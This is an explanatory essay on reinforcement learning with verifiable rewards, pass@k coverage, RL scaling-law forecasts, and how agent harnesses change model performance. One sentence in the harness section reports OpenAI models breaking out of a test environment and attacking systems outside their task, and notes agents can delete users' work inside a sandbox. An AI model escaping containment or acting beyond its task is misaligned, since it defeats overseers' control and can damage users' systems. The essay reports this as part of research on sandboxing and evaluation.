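In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers and assigns the rewards. For an algebra problem whose answer is 42, the model writes 16 attempts, each a stretch of reasoning (a chain of thought) followed by an answer. The program awards 1 to each attempt that answers 42 and 0 to the others. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests.

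A common version, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. People choose the problems and write the checker, so those parts are engineered. The model learns the steps between question and answer, which nobody specifies.

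If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to training. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of groups. If a model never solves the problem, it can improve on it only through what it learns from other problems. This is the main reason to doubt that the method can create abilities the model entirely lacks.

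### Counting attempts with pass@k

To separate reliability from range, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and its attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The score on a test is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows *p* exactly, researchers collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one of them:

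pass@k = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

For ten attempts with two correct and *k* = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Pass@k for a large *k* measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at least occasionally. The same comparison can show whether a new harness lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve.

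Suppose a test has two tasks. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per task | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 32 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

A user who asks once is much better off with the trained model. With 18 or more attempts, the untrained model has the higher average, because it will probably eventually solve the second task, which the trained model never solves.

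### Evidence that coverage shrinks

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Most of the models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better on single attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem the originals overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a mathematics test that also includes many physics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

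A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, so the researchers read some of the solutions themselves. They checked 25 school mathematics problems that the original model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had sound reasoning as well as the right answer. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, since a program almost never passes every test by luck.

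Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already write the solutions that the trained models produced. On one competition test, the original model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. The researchers also calculated the probability that the original model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found them as probable as the solutions the original readily wrote itself. That calculation used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, so it is weak support for a general claim.

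Distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed clearly above the original model in coverage. Even if reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its original range, distillation can, as long as a stronger model exists to supply the solutions.

### Evidence that coverage grows

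The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to reach the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as an AI benchmark, range from 0 to 999, so someone making 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the original caught up as the number of attempts rose, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear for the 2025 problems,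 which came out after the original model's training data had been collected.

Their explanation starts from the observation that a checker which sees only the answer still favours good reasoning, provided that good reasoning leads to the right answer more often than bad reasoning does. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and *q* the share of attempts with sound reasoning. For large groups, the average advantage of a sound attempt is

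(1 − *q*)(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α exceeds β. If *q* is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, a sound attempt averages +1.46 and a flawed one −0.36. Where a bad habit happens to produce right answers more often than sound reasoning does, the same mechanism strengthens the habit, as the researchers acknowledge. Their formula also doesn't show that sound reasoning was absent at the start. If *q* is zero, there is none to strengthen.

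The result holds under fairly narrow conditions. Wen and colleagues tested mainly one pair of models, and only on mathematics. The trained model gained little on two easier tests, where the original model already solved most problems within a few tries, and nothing on Minerva. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning in each solution several times, and checked some of the hardest problems by hand. Yue and colleagues' hand checks don't rely on a model's judgment, but they cover far fewer solutions.

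Reinforcement learning may do more to expand a model's abilities on tasks that require it to act in several rounds. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai (2026) tested tool-using models, varying both the number of attempts, *k*, and the number of rounds of interaction, *T*. On tasks that required combining steps in ways the original model couldn't alone, the trained model's lead grew as *k* increased. Fine-tuning on matched data reduced coverage of the same tasks, so Zhai attributes the gain to the model's own exploration rather than the content of the data. Zhai limits the claim to these compositional tasks and contrasts it with earlier results on mathematics problems that a model answers without tools.

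*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training tasks, can also take a model beyond its original range. This is plausible because training can reinforce only successful attempts. After practising on easier problems, a model may occasionally solve one that was out of reach before, and training can then reinforce that success.

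### Why the results differ

The most useful comparison of conditions is *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second version of Qwen on those problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Most often, especially in mathematics, training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had described.

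There were clear exceptions. On BoxNet, a reasoning task at which Qwen rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. On a programming test, Qwen's coverage rose or fell depending on whether the training data included programming. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen's and Gemma's coverage moved in opposite directions after training on the same data. A forecaster therefore can't infer the change in coverage from the training method alone, or from the change in pass@1.

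Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods Qwen used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 solutions per question each time. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that appeared in none of the original's 16. In one programming question, for example, all 16 original solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a binary search, which is faster.

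The original model may have already used some of those methods, but rarely. If it uses a method 5% of the time, 44% of samples of this size will not include that method. Pass@k can also make a rare ability look new. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Pass@256 then rises from 2.5% to 92%, although the model could already solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues study a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that changing how often it picks each strategy can widen or narrow coverage without adding any strategy.

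This explains most of the conflict. Coverage at *k* attempts depends mainly on problems with a success rate near one in *k*. It grows if training makes the right method for those problems more common and shrinks if training makes that method rarer. A modern base model already solves most problems in mathematics benchmarks occasionally, so coverage has little room to grow on them, though it had more on BoxNet.

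Defining a capability to include a stated success rate makes the word "new" less important for planning. A model that goes from 1% to 90% on a task has gained a capability that matters to anyone relying on a single attempt. The starting rate affects how much warning a developer could have had. A skill at 1% would probably have shown up in a few hundred attempts, but a skill at one in a million would have been missed by any test of practical size.

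### A curve with a ceiling

Pre-training loss can be forecast with a power law, but a success rate can't rise above 100%. For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped law:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and *R*(*C*) is the average success rate on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. *R*₀ is the starting success rate, and *A* is the ceiling that *R*(*C*) approaches as compute increases. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

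The researchers fitted the law to many versions of a training recipe, meaning the full set of choices about the algorithm and its settings. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They set aside 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, giving it 16 attempts at each problem.

Two of their runs differed in batch size, the number of attempts behind each update of the weights. With a batch size of 768, the fit gave *A* = 0.610, *B* = 1.92 and *C*mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. With 2,048, it gave *A* = 0.645, *B* = 1.70 and *C*mid = 10,909. If both runs start from an assumed success rate of 0.30, the law gives these values:

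| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The larger batch size looks clearly worse at 10,000 GPU-hours but eventually performs better. A developer who compared the two recipes on short runs, without fitting curves, would choose the one with the lower maximum performance.

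Other choices also change the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling, *A*, from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer solutions raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, though progress was slower at first. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, reached 0.710 and overtook the small one using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. Several widely discussed refinements, such as different ways of averaging the loss over attempts, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

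### How hard the forecasts were

Khatri and colleagues' largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours and a batch size of 2,048. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. They also trained one recipe three times and found that the estimated ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they suggest a margin of 0.02.

The forecast was easier than the size of this run suggests. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The remaining rise was therefore about three percentage points at most, whatever the starting rate. The test shows that the run stayed stable and levelled off where the law predicted, but not that anyone could have estimated the ceiling from the first 5,000 GPU-hours, when the success rate was still climbing steeply.

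The predicted ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything, while the S-shaped law predicted 0.645. The power law gave a realistic prediction only after Khatri and colleagues left out the early data.

Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped law with a simpler one, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

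*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + *b* log(*C*/*C*ref)

Here *b* is the rate of gain and *C*ref is a reference amount of compute. Meta had reported gains of this form for its model Muse Spark in April 2026. The researchers fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute in total. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps well and were often almost indistinguishable there, so the early data did not show which run was about to slow down. After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added programming problems levelled off, as the S-shaped law had predicted.

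Over this doubling of compute, the forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores across benchmarks, but less reliable for individual tests of programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had measured success on problems like those in training, whereas Cheng and colleagues included tests from other fields, where the effects of training are less regular. But Khatri and colleagues obtained clean curves for programming when they trained on it together with mathematics, so programming may be hard to forecast only when the test problems differ much from the training problems.

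### When the agent changes what it is learning

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested forecasts over much longer ranges, using video-game agents rather than language models. The researchers trained agents to play two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Game scores did not rise smoothly with compute, so the researchers replaced them with Elo ratings, treating each level as a match between two agents that the one with the higher score won.

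Elo rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute. A law fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP predicted Elo to within about 45 points at ten times that compute. At a hundred times, its predictions were about 80 points too high in both games. An agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one about 61% of the time, so the forecast was still useful. In Craftax, a similar law for the raw score failed badly even at ten times the compute.

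Despite these results, Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments. They point to Craftax, where a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. The agents first learned to fight enemies, which earns rewards on the opening level. They then learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more, and stopped fighting. The researchers suggest that this switch required little extra capacity, so the smaller network gained from seeing more of the game for the same compute.

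Pre-training text stays the same as the model learns, but in reinforcement learning the agent's behaviour determines what it sees next, and a newly learned skill can displace an old one. This is a good reason to expect irregular curves in some environments. However, the reversal occurred at small budgets in one game, and the law fitted above that range still predicted the best network size at 10¹⁸ FLOP to within 3%. The evidence shows that smooth scaling isn't guaranteed in every environment, but useful laws may still hold in many of them.

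### What can be known about a ceiling in advance

Once the success rate in a run begins to level off, developers can estimate its final value to within a few percentage points, as long as the model and recipe stay fixed and the problems are like those in training. They can then avoid paying for the last half of the run if it would add little. Before the success rate begins to level off, an S-shaped curve and a straight line can fit the same results, so the estimated ceiling depends heavily on which formula the forecaster chooses.

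Before any reinforcement learning, the best available guide to what it will achieve is the pre-trained model's coverage. Yue and colleagues treated the pre-trained model's pass@256 as an upper limit for the trained model's pass@1, and all six algorithms they tested ended more than 40 points below it. Even on BoxNet, where training widened coverage, the trained model scored 9.9% on single attempts, far below the 34.0% that the original model reached with 1,024 attempts. Longer training is not guaranteed to stay within this limit, and Zhai's results give some reason to expect that agents with tools will exceed it. Developers can still measure coverage with little compute on any task that has a checker.

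A ceiling also applies only to one training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised theirs by changing the numerical precision, the batch size, the length of the solutions and the model. An accurate forecast that a particular run will level off at 61% may therefore be of little use in predicting what the same developer will achieve six months later.

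## Designed software around a learned model: tools, harnesses and extra computation

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can't open a file, run a program or keep a record of one call for the next. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies these functions. Programmers write the harness, and they can read, test and replace it without changing the model's weights. The success rate at the end of training therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and a better harness can raise it.

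### One task through the loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a program sorts dates wrongly. The harness combines its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns a request to run the program's tests. The harness checks that the request is correctly formatted and that the user's settings allow it, then runs the tests in a sandbox, an area cut off from the rest of the computer. Two tests fail, and the harness stores this result and includes it in the next prompt. The model then requests a file, proposes a change and requests another test run. The loop ends when the model's output states that the task is finished, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

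Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe the loop in symbols. Let *s*ₜ be everything the harness has stored by step *t*, and *c*(*s*ₜ) the part that it puts into the prompt. Then

*a*ₜ = the model's response to *c*(*s*ₜ)

*s*ₜ₊₁ = the harness's update of *s*ₜ with the action *a*ₜ and its result *o*ₜ

The weights stay the same throughout. By step 20, the model can draw only on what it learned in training and what *c* selects. If the harness drops the failed tests from the prompt to save space, even a very capable model may repeat work or fix the wrong thing.

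In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines. It consists of a loop, one tool (the command line), a list of messages that grows without limit, and caps on steps and cost. Anthropic's Claude Code, by comparison, has 43 tools. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests to check each repair, are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because developers reported the scores themselves, for different models and at different dates.

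Much of the extra code in large harnesses restricts the model, so a harness can lower a system's power as well as raise it. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, list eight components and separate the sandbox, which limits what programs can reach, from permissions, which limit what the agent may do without asking. Even when the sandbox works, an agent can delete a user's work inside it. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often they attack systems outside their task. Gertler and colleagues note that OpenAI reported, from its own preliminary tests, that its production harness and instructions can cut the rate more than 100-fold compared with its research set-up.

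### Tools, repeated attempts and longer reasoning

Tools help by supplying something the weights lack, such as a reliable procedure for arithmetic or a web page written after training ended.

A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token, which restricts what it can work out if it has to answer at once. Longer reasoning lets it write out intermediate results, read them back and build on them, as the small multiplication network did with its worked steps. In 2022 researchers obtained such chains of thought just by putting a few examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) report in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that, on two sets of mathematics problems, this helped Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than an increase to 540 billion parameters did. The prompting method used up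 to ten times as much computation per answer.

Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, which pass@k measures, but a user also needs to know which attempt to keep. For a programming problem, the harness can run tests. For an arithmetic problem, it can choose the most common answer, so if 50 attempts give 5 and 20 give 4, it submits 5. It can also use a verifier, a model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct. With enough attempts, the effect can be large. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, a programming system, solved more problems with a million samples than a 9-billion-parameter version solved with a thousand.

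### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a quiz can represent very different amounts of progress. To compare enhancements, Davidson and colleagues convert each one into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
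2. Measure the score *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

In steps 1 and 3, developers should have trained the models as efficiently as possible, so that *C* and *C*′ are the least compute that could produce those scores.

Toolformer shows how this works. It is a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Pre-training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and the fine-tuning about 10¹⁹, or roughly 0.1% as much. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer beat the much larger GPT-3, which had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A model without tools would therefore need more compute than GPT-3 to match it, and

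gain > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

On another set of questions, Toolformer beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model, for a gain above 7. On translation, it had a translator but showed no significant improvement, so the gain was about 1.

The figure of 20 is probably too high. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size, so a well-trained model could have reached the same scores with less compute. Toolformer also doesn't isolate the effect of designed software, because fine-tuning changed the model's weights.

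Davidson and colleagues used results from other researchers' papers to estimate the gain for a range of enhancements. Most gains were above 5, and many were above 20.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | about 9 on several reasoning tests | none | up to 10 |
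| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | above 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS, an agent that searches over its own actions | above 10 on short programs | none | about 80 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science tests; above 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human instructions and ratings) | above 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

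The one-time compute required was usually below 1% of training compute, and sometimes below 0.01%. These figures don't include human labour. One verifier required people to judge 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds per step.

A gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as good as one trained with 20 times the compute. More pre-training tends to improve a model at most things, while a calculator improves arithmetic. InstructGPT's enormous gain came from a measure of human preference that its developers had trained it to satisfy. A high figure can also mean only that extra compute does little for a particular test. For one improved verifier, Davidson and colleagues had an improvement of 8 points, and a larger model with about 200 times the compute that scored 20 points higher. Assuming that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, they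 calculated

gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

If the larger model had scored only 10 points higher, the same improvement would have counted as a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69. For one mathematics test, this kind of calculation produced a gain of 1.2 million, which the researchers found implausible.

The estimates are also dated, because they describe models from about 2020 to 2023 and developers have since built several of the enhancements into ordinary training. Instruction fine-tuning is now standard, and reinforcement learning rewards chains of thought that lead to right answers. A researcher repeating step 1 today would struggle to find a leading model without these enhancements. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought when they used data on newer models.

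### The same model in different harnesses

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured the effect of harnesses more directly by testing five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and reading files. One harness had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before it started. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored up to 28 points more in one harness than in another. The results did not support Starace's prediction, made before collecting data, that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Among Anthropic's three models, the most capable gained the most from structured harnesses on the harder questions.

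The 28-point gap is an uncertain estimate. It excludes attempts that a software defect spoiled, and counting those as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also used a web browser where the other two used a search service, so some of the gap may come from the tools. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, but most people would switch it on for hard questions.

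The largest gaps tend to appear when one harness suits the task and the other does not. Zhang and colleagues cite results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests models in several harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for software repair and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 also lost 34 points, from 46% to 12%.

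Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved harness compressed the stored text and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
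| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model came first in one of the harnesses. The total variance of the nine scores splits into three parts:

total = differences between models' averages + differences between harnesses' averages + interaction

Harnesses account for about 88% of the variance in this table and models for about 3%. The rest is the interaction, which is the extent to which a change of harness helps some models more than others. But the researchers deliberately picked three models of similar strength and three very different harnesses, which makes such a result likely. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only two to five tasks apart out of 100, so chance could have produced some of the changes in the models' rank between harnesses.

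Public leaderboards contain similar gaps. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standardised harness. The lower score is better for comparing models, because the others ran in the same harness, but the higher score is more relevant to what the system can do as its developer would run it.

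Some harnesses score higher because they use more computation. Gertler and colleagues report a comparison in which a single agent spent 20 minutes and $9 on a video game that didn't work. The same model, in a harness with several agents, produced a working game in six hours for $200. Such a comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the harness's design and how much from the $191 of extra computation.

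### Letting a program improve the harness

Developers have started to automate harness design. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent read the records of another agent's runs and edited that agent's harness accordingly. The records showed, for example, that the agent often saved its changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Adding only a check before submission can raise the pass rate by over 2%, because the model could already repair the bugs but was getting no credit for fixes missing from its submission.

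Fixes like this one make existing abilities more reliable, but others might let a model do things it could not do before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tried to distinguish the two by giving models up to 128 attempts per task, as researchers had done for reinforcement learning. They used Meta-Harness, an automatic method in which Claude Opus 5 read earlier versions of a harness, with their scores and logs, and proposed up to 40 new ones. The weights of the model doing the tasks did not change. They compared this model in the new harnesses with a stronger alternative in the original harness, either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning.

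On LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges in a legal case, they used two open models from OpenAI with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters:

| Model and harness | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, original harness | 18.9% | 53% |
| 20 billion, optimised harness | 44.0% | 56% |
| 120 billion, original harness | 28.0% | 60% |

With a single attempt, the small model in the optimised harness led the large model by 16 points. The large model caught up at 11 attempts and finished four points ahead. The optimised harness mostly made the small model consistent on cases it could already solve. The small model still solved 49 of the 53 cases it had solved within 64 attempts in the original harness, and it solved seven new ones. Those 49 cases accounted for 21 of the 25 points it gained on single attempts.

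The pattern was similar on the hardest questions in HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from different Wikipedia articles. Kim and colleagues optimised a harness for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and compared it with the 32-billion-parameter version. After they gave hard questions more weight in the optimisation, the small model solved 59.3% of them on a single attempt, against 59.5% for the large one. Within 128 attempts, it solved 73.2%, against 78.0% for the large model and 70.7% for the small model in its original harness. Those last three percentages would correspond to 30, 32 and 29 questions out of 41, so the differences between them are very few questions. None of the 40 candidate harnesses from the main run beat the large model on these questions at any number of attempts.

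The same benchmark has the clearest example of a harness that extended what a model could do. One question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched once, then used a restatement of the question as its second search. In 128 runs it never retrieved the summary of the article on George Litto, the producer, and the model reported that the sources did not mention the producer. The optimised harness used the name found in the first search as its second query. It retrieved the summary in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122. More attempts with the old harness would have helped little, because it kept searching with the wrong query.

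This probably explains why harnesses did better on tasks in which the model interacts with its surroundings. In LawBench, the harness can only change how the fixed text of a case is presented. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer applications, each action leads to new information. On AppWorld's hard tasks, optimised harnesses raised coverage at 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The same model also reached 92.1% with the original harness when it reasoned for longer.

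A harness tuned to one set of tasks can lower performance on others. Kim and colleagues moved the harness that had done well on LawBench to three new classification tasks, and its coverage at 64 attempts fell 6 to 11 points below that of the original harness. The cause was visible in the code. The harness chose its prompt by the number and length of the possible labels, and when there were many short labels it chose a prompt that allowed several answers. That suits legal cases, which can involve more than one charge, but one of the new tasks, sorting customers' messages to a bank, required exactly one label. For a message from a customer who needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model gave two labels and failed, even though one was correct. A programmer could fix this by changing one rule, whereas a similar fault in the model's weights would have been much harder to find.

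### Whether better models need less harness

As models improve, they may need less designed support. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested this on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions in which an agent has up to 24 hours to build a predictive model and is ranked against human competitors. They kept the agent's model, the hardware and the time fixed, and changed one part of the harness at a time.

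The largest improvement by far came from letting the model read files, run code and correct errors itself, whereas older harnesses only asked it for a complete program. Nothing added after that helped significantly. Four strategies for deciding which earlier solution to build on gave similar results. The widest gap between them was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +6.6. A single agent beat 66.5% of the human entries. Three agents in parallel beat 67.8%, a difference within the margin of error, but they beat 58.9% when they could send each other messages. The parallel agents produced better solutions on average but were worse at choosing the best one to submit.

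Brilliantov and colleagues then compared their simple agent with four elaborate published harnesses. The simple agent matched or beat all four with every leading model they tried, on both MLE-bench and a second benchmark of scientific research tasks. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one of the elaborate harnesses had a higher average, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The researchers conclude that training models as coding agents can replace much of the structure that people used to design by hand.

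Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will still need harnesses, because a model can make fewer errors but can't supply its own feedback. They point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them as its models improved. In their experiment, the full harness beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The minimal harness in Zhang and colleagues' experiment stopped after 50 steps and couldn't retry a failed call. The simple agent on MLE-bench worked for 24 hours and had tools for checking the remaining time and managing background jobs. That agent's basic harness was already good, and the experiments show that more elaborate ones added nothing to it. The idea that training can replace designed structure is therefore about right for hand-designed search strategies and teams of agents in machine-learning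 work, which is close to what developers train coding models to do. It is wrong for tools and computer access, which made more difference than anything else in the study. DeepSeek's finished V4 models gained more from that access than the preview versions had, so further training seems to have made the harness more useful to them. We can't learn much from either study about fields such as legal work or general research, where Starace's results suggest that structure can still matter a lot.

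### How a designed aid becomes a learned skill

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes planning, tool use and error recovery as moving from the harness into the model's weights. Chain of thought, the most familiar case, began as a few examples in the prompt, and models now reason at length without them.

Reinforcement learning can build only on successful attempts, and an aid in the prompt makes success more common. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a model on simulated household tasks before any training on them. The model succeeded in 1.3% of attempts in the sparsest of three harnesses and 13.9% in the richest. If every task had these average success rates, a group of 16 attempts would include at least one success to reinforce 19% of the time in the sparsest harness and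 91% of the time in the richest. If what the model learns then carries over to prompts without the aid, it no longer needs the aid.

*PATS* (2026) looked for this carry-over on household tasks of the same kind. The researchers wrote notes in ordinary language describing skills drawn from earlier successes and failures. They trained two copies of a small model, one with the notes in its prompt and one without. When the notes were removed, the copy that had trained with them gave 24 successful solutions a higher probability than the other copy did. This is direct evidence that training with the notes had changed the weights in a useful way, though the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the 24 solutions came from runs in which it had used the notes.

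Training a model does not replace all the benefits of the software designed around it. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), researchers improved an agent's tools while they trained its model, and also gave the model written skills. For the final tests, they removed the skills and compared the improved tools with the original ones. On one benchmark, the improved tools added 4.8 points for this model, but only 2.0 points for a model trained with the original tools. Training with the improved tools had made the model better at using them.

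Whether a model can learn to do without an aid seems to depend on what the aid provides. A model can learn to follow advice and procedures, such as "check the result before you submit", without being told. But a search engine provides information that is not in the weights, and a model cannot gain permission to use a company's database through learning. A calculator is in between, because a network can learn to multiply, but the calculator is more reliable and uses less computation.

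Training with a particular harness can also tie a model to it. *Work Agents* (2026) notes that the harness must provide the interfaces the model learned to rely on. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), a commentator's blog post, raises the concern that large developers are making their models less general in this way. It describes a programmer's trouble getting GPT and Claude models to behave as he wanted in an independent harness. That is an anecdote, but it fits the results above. A model's score in an unfamiliar harness may understate what it can do in the one it was trained with.

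### Forecasting a model and its harness together

A forecast of a test score has to specify the harness as well as the model. Forecasters should use the same harness for every model if they want to know how fast models are improving, and the best available harness for each model if they want to know what systems will be able to do. A series that mixes the two approaches can be badly misleading. If Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro had appeared three months apart, they would have looked like a gain of 9.5 points in that time, although the model's weights had not changed.

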